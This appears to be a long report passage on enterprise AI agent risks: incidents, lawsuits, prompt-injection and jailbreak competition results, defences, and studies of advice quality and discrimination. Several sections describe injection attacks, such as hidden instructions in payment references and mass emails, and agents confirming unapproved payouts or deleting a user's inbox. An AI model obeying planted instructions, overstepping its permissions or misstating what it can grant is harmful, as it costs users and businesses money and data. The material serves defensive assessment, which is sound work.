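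An incident at a small British online shop was closer to a jailbreak and did much less damage. A customer spent an hour talking to the shop's chatbot about percentages and a theoretical order until it offered 25% off and then 80%, along with a discount code. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds and threatened to sue when the shop didn't fulfil it. According to dev.ua, the code was fake and the owner refunded the customer. The evidence is thin because the story comes from the owner's Reddit post and has no court record behind it. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa uses the case to ask whether a chatbot can have apparent authority, the legal principle that a business may be bound by someone who reasonably appears to speak for it. The shop lost little because its chatbot could only write text, whereas Instagram's assistant could reset passwords.

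### Incorrect advice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is an early ruling on incorrect advice from a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy required passengers to ask before flying, and the airline refused to pay. According to Revision Legal, it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The tribunal awarded Moffatt a partial refund of C$650.88, or about US$482 according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*. The failure came to light because Moffatt relied on the answer and then fought the refusal. Checking the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy would have prevented it.

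Companies were still making this mistake more than two years later. In July 2026, the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). The company had emailed a customer that their subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, so the true increase was about 5%. When the customer questioned the price, the agent confirmed that it would more than double. A person had made the original error, but the agent repeated it with the company's authority when the customer asked the company to check it.

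A home-warranty dispute in Utah is closer to finance, since a home warranty works much like insurance. Moneywise, citing KSL News, reports that a homeowner named Brown asked the warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000 to replace his air conditioner. The chatbot agreed in writing and, by his account, told him several times that the money was coming, but he never received it. The contract determines whether the company owed him the money, but the chatbot should not have been able to confirm a payout that nobody had approved.

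Comparable health care cases confirmed by a ruling or a company's admission are hard to find. Their scarcity doesn't show that such failures are rare, because a patient may never learn that an answer was wrong, and hospitals have good reason under privacy rules not to publish the conversation.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading discrimination case concerns software that screens job applicants. Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations, including features that compare a résumé with a job posting and measure how well an application fits a vacancy. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for over 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. He alleges that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning it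 disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it to.

In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Workday never employed Mobley or made the hiring decisions, and he doesn't claim that it was his prospective employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The ruling means that a provider may be held responsible for what its software does when a deployer uses it.

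In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, which leaves more of such enforcement to private lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

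According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts had taken. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Sunil (2026) reports in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* that claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law also survived in June.

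On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to bar applicants from suing as a class and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the proposed classes could include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

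If Workday is right about configuration, an assessor would have to compare outcomes between groups at each employer, because a fairness test of the product would not establish what happened at any one of them. Workday also contends that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. A record of which applicants the software scored, and how, would resolve that point, but rejected applicants normally see only the rejection.

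### What the counts leave out

OWASP publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents as well as its risk lists. Claw Times lists the eight cases in OWASP's round-up for early 2026. Only one, GrafanaGhost, is labelled as an indirect prompt injection, and it is described as a way data could escape, with no named victim. Another is the internal leak at Meta. In a third, an agent running in OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, deleted the contents of a user's inbox. Like the email deletion in Anthropic's example, that failure does not clearly fit any of the five concerns.

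Other cases on the list involve attackers' use of AI or compromised software, rather than failures of a company's own agent. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The breach at Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI laboratories, came through a compromised software component called LiteLLM.

Claw Times also writes that attackers exploited Google's Vertex AI platform. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes the same case as a scenario that researchers uncovered, in which an agent with excessive permissions could reach sensitive data. The more cautious version is probably right, and the difference shows how easily a demonstration can be misreported as an attack. OWASP (2025) states that its round-ups combine documented exploits with research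 findings, so the number of entries can't be used as a count of victims.

OWASP's expert ranking of risks can differ widely from a ranking by incident count. In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked second, which was consistent with the incident data. Misinformation ranked seventh but was among the most frequent risks in that data. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams' efforts to stop it. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it.

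A June OWASP report on agents appears to reach the opposite conclusion, which Help Net Security summarized in the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The two reports cover different systems, and the same incident can be classified as a prompt injection by its cause or as a leak by its result. Sorting incidents by cause will therefore show more prompt injection than sorting them by harm.

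Neither method gives a failure rate, because public records don't show how often the systems worked. Meta hasn't published how many legitimate password resets its assistant handled, so a rate can't be calculated from the 20,225 notifications. That total is also uncertain, because Meta told Nebraska that its figure of 37 affected users in the state was an upper bound and might include account owners who had reset their own passwords.

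The number of hidden failures is also unknown. Other passengers may have received the same answer as Moffatt and paid the full fare. An email like the one in EchoLeak could tell Copilot not to mention the email, leaving the user with no reason to suspect a theft. Public databases can't fill these gaps because they depend on press reports, which they sometimes distort. For example, the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the incident to a "rogue" agent acting without approval, whereas Knowles describes an engineer who followed bad advice.

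The most common concerns in the incident lists only partly match those that reach court. Leaks are common in the lists, but they often come to light through breach notices, such as Meta's letters to state attorneys general. Incorrect advice is also common and has produced a ruling, though for a small sum. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims, so no one is known to have a loss to sue over. OWASP's list is about security, so its eight cases unsurprisingly omit discrimination. A company that judged its risks by security incidents alone would therefore miss the concern that has produced the lawsuit with by far the most potential claimants.

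## Attack tests: prompt injection and jailbreaks

Controlled tests can measure how often prompt injection succeeds because they count failed attempts as well as successful ones, while incident records leave out the failures. In a large public competition, attackers succeeded against every model tested, though only a few attempts in a hundred worked. Some newer models resist far better, but even a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

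### Why the model cannot just ignore instructions in data

A language model reads commands and data as one stream of text, so developers can only label the parts and train the model to prioritize the bank's instructions. But the labels are also text, and training makes the model likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it.

A strict rule never to act on retrieved text would stop the agent from doing its job. The agent refunds a fee because the transactions it retrieves show a duplicate. Users also ask agents to follow instructions in documents, such as notes on how to fill in a form. The model therefore has to judge which retrieved text can legitimately influence its actions, and an attacker can make malicious text look legitimate.

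### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which members of the public competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. It took place on an online platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In one successful attack, a user sent several messages to get an AI medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records. The paper calls this prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker was the user.

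A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered tool calls, coding and computer use, in which an agent operates programs through the screen. Participants tried to manipulate the agent without the user noticing, and succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

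The average participant succeeded about 19 times in nearly 600 attempts, so the failures probably included many steps towards an attack that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which Dziemian and colleagues take as a sign of a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. An attacker who cannot experiment on a bank's own agent may therefore learn something useful from a different one.

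The organisers gave each developer the data on attacks against its own models. For publication, they picked 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models but on none of the closed models, which their developers do not release for download. An assessor who ran only those 95 against an agent built on a closed model would probably record no successes.

Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack the agent software that companies run in production. This contest tests something closer to what an enterprise buys, since a finished product has filters and permissions that a test scenario may lack.

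### Rates after repeated attempts

A bank needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed eventually, which the success rate per attempt doesn't directly show. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches about 63% at 100. A fraudster who hides instructions in the reference field of one-cent payments could make 100 attempts for a dollar.

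Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance after a hundred attempts to just under 10%, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts again has a 63% chance. Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the bank blocked a sender after five failed attempts, the chance at the original 1% rate would be just under 5%. This would work only if the bank detected the failed attempts and the fraudster couldn't open new accounts.

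Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. A single attempt against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the cumulative rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt and practically 100% by the 200th.

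A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If half of an agent's tasks were immune and attacks on the other half succeeded 2% of the time, the average would still be 1%. But after a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen task, the chance of success would be about 43%, not the 63% expected if every task had a 1% success rate. An attacker who learns from each failure would have a higher chance.

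An attacker can also send the same attack to many targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If such attacks succeed 1% of the time on average, the attacker would expect ten successes. But if the agents all run on the same model with similar settings, they will tend to fail together, so the number could be close to zero or close to a thousand.

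### What the developers report

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and published the model's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. Gray Swan built the benchmark from its competitions, in partnership with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and with model developers. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios, and ran the tests itself. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

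| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison. It notes that Gray Swan probably tested competitors through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because people tailor attacks to the model they are attacking.

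Gray Swan used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody rewrote them when they failed against Fable 5.1. A determined attacker who studied the model would probably succeed more often than the 1.0% suggests.

The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of tool use cases. On this evidence, a bank whose agent issues refunds through a defined tool faces less risk than one whose agent clicks through an old banking program on a screen.

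The older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 23% of these runs because it replaces Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology or hacking are triggered. Attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. The switch did no visible harm, although five successes are too few for a close comparison. An assessor testing Fable 5.1 may therefore also be testing Opus 4.8.

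OpenAI separates direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August 2026 update covered three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. For Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct rate. An enterprise that tested its agent only by typing hostile messages into the chat window could therefore miss most of the danger.

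OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be ranked against each other because the companies used different attacks and tasks. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out a month after the GPT-5.6 update, and by November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reviewing the successor to Fable 5.1. A flagship model's rate also doesn't apply to the cheaper models that companies often choose for routine work. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model from October, is much better at ignoring hidden commands than its predecessor (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*), so agents still running on the older model lack that improvement.

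### Jailbreaks

Attackers need a jailbreak only if the model refuses their plain requests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and it refused in 90.3% of attempts. It also refused 85.7% of harmful computer-use tasks (96 of 112), while Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the results measure the model alone. A skilled attacker would presumably get further than these plain requests did.

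A model can get better at resisting hidden instructions while getting worse at refusing harmful requests, and a single score for "adversarial robustness" would hide the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

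Developers' jailbreak research concentrates on extreme misuse. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, whose extra safeguards mainly cover biology and hacking. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but even if it was right, it was assessing whether the outputs could contribute to serious real-world harm.

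A bank has more ordinary worries, such as a customer talking the refund agent into waiving a fee against policy. That isn't dangerous by Anthropic's measure, and the model's developer has never seen the bank's policy. The contest with the medical assistant is closer to what enterprises fear, since the attacker broke a rule about one patient's records. Only a test with the deployer's own rules and tools would show how well the agent follows those rules under attack.

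### Filters, training and permission limits

Google DeepMind, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, recommends three layers of protection: training the model to resist attacks, checking its inputs and outputs, and placing guardrails in the surrounding system. The evidence for these layers differs in type and strength.

Filters help, but less than their results against known attacks suggest. In the February tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's added safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, explains that attacks built from fixed templates are easy to filter because they don't adapt to the filter. Newer methods use a second model to rewrite an attack until it works, or train a model to attack by rewarding it for each success.

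The designer of a filter has to commit to it first, and the attacker can then look for what it misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection fail against stronger attacks adapted to them. Google reached a similar conclusion about its own baseline defences, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Combining filters should help if they fail on different attacks. Anthropic's coding product inspects material before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both, but the figure would be 10% if both missed the same attacks. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, got past three defences in a row.

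Stricter filters also stop more legitimate work. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's hacking filters deliberately cautious and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. These filters target misuse, but a bank would face the same trade-off if its prompt-injection filter rejected every payment reference containing a request.

Training has produced the largest measured gain in these tests. Gray Swan ran its benchmark on the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, so most of the fall from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 probably comes from the model itself. A bank can choose a resistant model but usually can't train one, and it has to check resistance again whenever the provider replaces the model.

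Tests of training also need attackers who adapt. Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. But automated attackers can be too weak to be informative. *Climbing the Hill* reports that attackers trained with two earlier methods found no successful attack on leading models, so they had nothing to learn from. The human attackers in Gray Swan's competition broke all 13 models. Anthropic, whose Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in that competition, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released the model.

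Limits on what an agent can access or do don't depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security company Penligent, is to design systems so that a successful manipulation can do little damage. The argument for limits is strong, though it rests more on reasoning than on measured success rates. The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. Limits reduce the damage per success, while filters and training reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

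Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts on the bank's agent, each with a 1% chance of obtaining a $500 refund. The expected loss is $5,000. A filter that stops half of the successful attacks reduces it to $2,500, and capping refunds at $100 instead reduces it to $1,000. If the payment system returns a fee only to the account that paid it, the fraudster gets nothing, even if the hidden text misleads the model. Similarly, the medical assistant could not have disclosed another patient's records if the database had released only the logged-in patient's records.

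Limits can also fail or make an agent less useful. The defences that EchoLeak got past included a list of permitted websites. A $100 cap sends a customer with a genuine $350 claim to a member of staff. Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed, but some jobs require both abilities. An email assistant with only one of them would be much less useful.

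### What a filtering control should specify

If a control only requires a company to filter inputs or detect attacks, a filter that stops old attacks and little else can satisfy it. The control would be stronger if it set a maximum success rate for attacks after a stated number of attempts and allowed testers to change their attacks after seeing how the filter responds. It would also need a limit on false alarms, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test.

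The tests should cover each route by which text reaches the agent. A filter on the chat window would not check the payment reference, which arrives through the account look-up. Because computer use, coding and tool use differ, a good result in one setting does not establish that the agent will resist attacks in another. A new model or a new tool should trigger a retest.

Some attacks succeed even against a demanding filtering control, so the next safeguard is to limit what the agent can do. The bank would protect more money by requiring its payment system to check the amount and recipient of every refund than by adding a second filter. An assessor could test this check by requesting a refund to the wrong account.

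## Tests for incorrect advice and discrimination

A tester who attacks an agent can usually tell when the attack has worked, because the agent has sent money or disclosed a record. Incorrect advice is harder to test for because someone first has to establish the right answer. Testing for discrimination requires comparing many cases. Studies of health advice have found that models can often produce the right answer, but the people using them end up with a wrong one. In hiring tests, recent models show none of the bias against Black-sounding names that a 2023 model showed, but other cues about a person still change what models recommend.

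### Four kinds of incorrect advice

The bank's agent could mislead the customer who was charged twice in at least four ways:

- **Fabrication:** it invents a ninety-day deadline for disputing charges that appears nowhere in the bank's terms.
- **Omission:** it explains the dispute form correctly but leaves out the sixty-day deadline.
- **Unsuitable advice:** it recommends an account that locks up her savings for a year, although she has said she needs the money next month.
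- **Correct advice misunderstood:** it gives the right deadline, but she counts the sixty days from the wrong date.

Fabrication, omission, unsuitable advice and misunderstanding each need their own test. An assessor can catch fabrication by comparing the agent's statements with the bank's terms, but catching an omission requires a list of what a good answer contains. Unsuitable advice may be true and complete, and wrong only for the particular customer. Misunderstandings can be found only by checking what real people do after reading the answer.

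### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), the strongest study of health advice, tested members of the public along with the models. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever it normally would, mostly web searches. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

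When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with these users, the control group chose the right care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

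In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Carelessness does not fully explain this, since the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of them were correct. Some of the advice was also plainly wrong. When two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

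*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also compares the trial with two cheaper tests. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. When a second model played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but the scenarios they found easy differed from those real people found easy. An assessor who relied on either test would have had little warning of how the public would perform.

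The trial ran from August to October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but it would take another trial with real people to find out whether this also helps users choose between several suggestions.

### Newer systems, answer formats and omissions

Tests of more recent systems have produced alarming figures that depend heavily on how the testers asked. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Those 64 responses came from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma attacks and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication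 of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the tool made no such error in 128 responses.

The prompt required the tool to answer with a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergencies, these models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered in their own words. In every free-text error, the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as 24 to 48 hours.

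The format had the opposite effect on a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong all 25 times when it had to pick a lettered answer and right all 25 times in free text. So an assessor should test a health agent in the format that patients see, and decide in advance whether "see a doctor today" is an acceptable answer to an emergency.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in newer versions. The most accurate version, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time.

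*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured omissions in AI medical advice, using 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient, so the test penalises leaving out a urine test as well as recommending a wrong drug. In results updated through mid-2026, following a model's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A control that checks whether each sentence is true would miss these, because advice can leave out a necessary test without saying anything false.

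*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, found that fabrication was comparatively rare. Five physicians flagged invented content in none of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and in 0.7% of Claude's. They saw clear differences in quality between the three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. If that holds more widely, user satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent's advice is correct.

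Doctors gain more from these tools than the public did in the Oxford trial. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often left out useful recommendations from the model, and they scored below leading models used alone.

### Why a cited source does not prove an answer right

An agent that cites its sources makes fabrication easier to catch, because a reader can look for the passage. But a citation can establish only that the source contains the claim. The source may be out of date or cover a different situation. For example, a bank's agent might give a customer who paid by credit card the wrong deadline for a dispute by accurately quoting the terms for debit cards.

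Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how citations affect readers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant for skin diseases that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with the sources, judged whether the sources supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

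CORA was more often right when its citations seemed to support its answer. It was right on 92.9% of questions when most physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they judged that none did. About one supported answer in fourteen was still wrong, and those errors were persuasive. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if the sources seemed not to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did seem to support it.

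The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers looked well supported, so the wrong answers with good-looking sources may have been more convincing for other reasons. The gap is still wide enough to matter for audits. An agent can meet a control that requires a citation with every answer and still make the errors that trained physicians are least likely to resist. An assessor would have to check that the cited passage applies to the customer's case and that nothing elsewhere in the documents overrides it.

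### A benchmark of a bank's support agent

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests a customer service agent similar to the bank's. It extends τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's policy. In the banking version, τ-Banking, the agent receives no rules at the start. According to *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), it has to find them in 698 documents, along with 51 tools beyond the 14 it always has.

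In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks with a customer who has a hidden goal and is played by another model. The agent asks questions, searches the documents and uses its tools to change records in a database. It passes if the final database exactly matches the result the benchmark's designers worked out in advance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published pass rates were around 25% on a single attempt. When the designers put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best models still reached only about 40%, so the models had trouble applying policies as well as finding them. Those scores date from early 2026, and current models may do considerably better.

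τ-Banking also measures consistency with a figure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k separate attempts. If an agent had a 90% chance on every task, it would solve a given task four times out of four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A bank should care about this figure because many customers ask the same thing. An agent that answers a common question correctly nine times in ten is misinforming a tenth of the people who ask it.

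The score on this benchmark depends on the database, so an agent could tell the customer the wrong deadline and still pass if it changed the right records. An agent can also reach the right result improperly, for instance by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it, so *CXBench* (2026) scores the procedure separately from the outcome. *FraudBench* (2026) points out that τ-Banking tests whether agents complete legitimate requests, not whether they resist a fraudster.

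*J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the older τ-bench tasks are still impossible for any agent to solve, and that the scoring overstates some models' performance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real people, which is consistent with what the Oxford researchers found with simulated patients. A bank could avoid some of these problems by writing tasks from its own policies and real customer conversations, but someone would have to work out the right answers.

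### Unsuitable financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) also used prompts written by ordinary people. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing, then gave those prompts to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answers into amounts to save and invest. The researchers used these amounts in a simulation of people's working lives and retirement, with realistic job losses and market returns, and compared the results with standard economic theory.

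Most of the advice was sound. People who followed it would have invested in diversified funds, taken less risk as they got older, and in nearly all cases saved more than $10,000 by age 30. But the model relied on rules of thumb and round numbers, and after a job loss its advice led to sharp spending cuts even for people with enough savings to avoid them. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. The study judged the advice against a theory of good financial planning, because nobody can yet observe how people who follow it will fare over forty years.

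Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested for unsuitable advice without defining a right portfolio. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients whose age, income, savings and other circumstances varied independently, asked four GPT models to invest for each, and estimated how much each fact influenced the result. To measure how concentrated the influence was, they squared each fact's share and added up the squares. The total is 1 if a single fact accounts for all the influence, and 1/k if k facts share it equally.

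For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the total was 0.78, roughly what one fact with 88% of the influence would produce. That fact was the client's stated risk tolerance. It had 57% to 88% of the influence in most of the models, and income barely counted. GPT-5.4 spread the influence more evenly. A reviewer could find each recommendation reasonable, because the fault is visible only when a comparison of many clients shows that those with different incomes get much the same portfolio.

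A tester can check whether an agent's advice accounts for a relevant fact, such as when the client needs the money, by changing that fact and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Paired tests for discrimination

The usual test for discrimination changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) recounts how US housing enforcement has long used such tests. Two buyers with similar means and needs but of different races visit the same agent, and investigators compare the homes they are offered. Economists adapted the method to job applications by sending employers matched résumés under different names. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names.

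A tester can easily submit thousands of pairs to a language model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), for example, uses pairs of mortgage applicants who share a credit score, income and other risk factors, and differ only in a racially associated name. If the decisions differ systematically, the name must have caused the difference.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 for racial discrimination in hiring. Each model acted as a hiring manager for 24,024 pairs of applicants and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer, so the result depends on the remaining pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name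 in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), although two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the later models also favoured women. The table shows four of the 14 models.

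| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues think developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral. The OpenAI models fit that explanation, but other recent models still show gaps. A reversed gap is still a problem because it disadvantages other applicants.

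*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) extended the test to lending and medical triage. It asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. The order of the list mattered at least as much as any name, since the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

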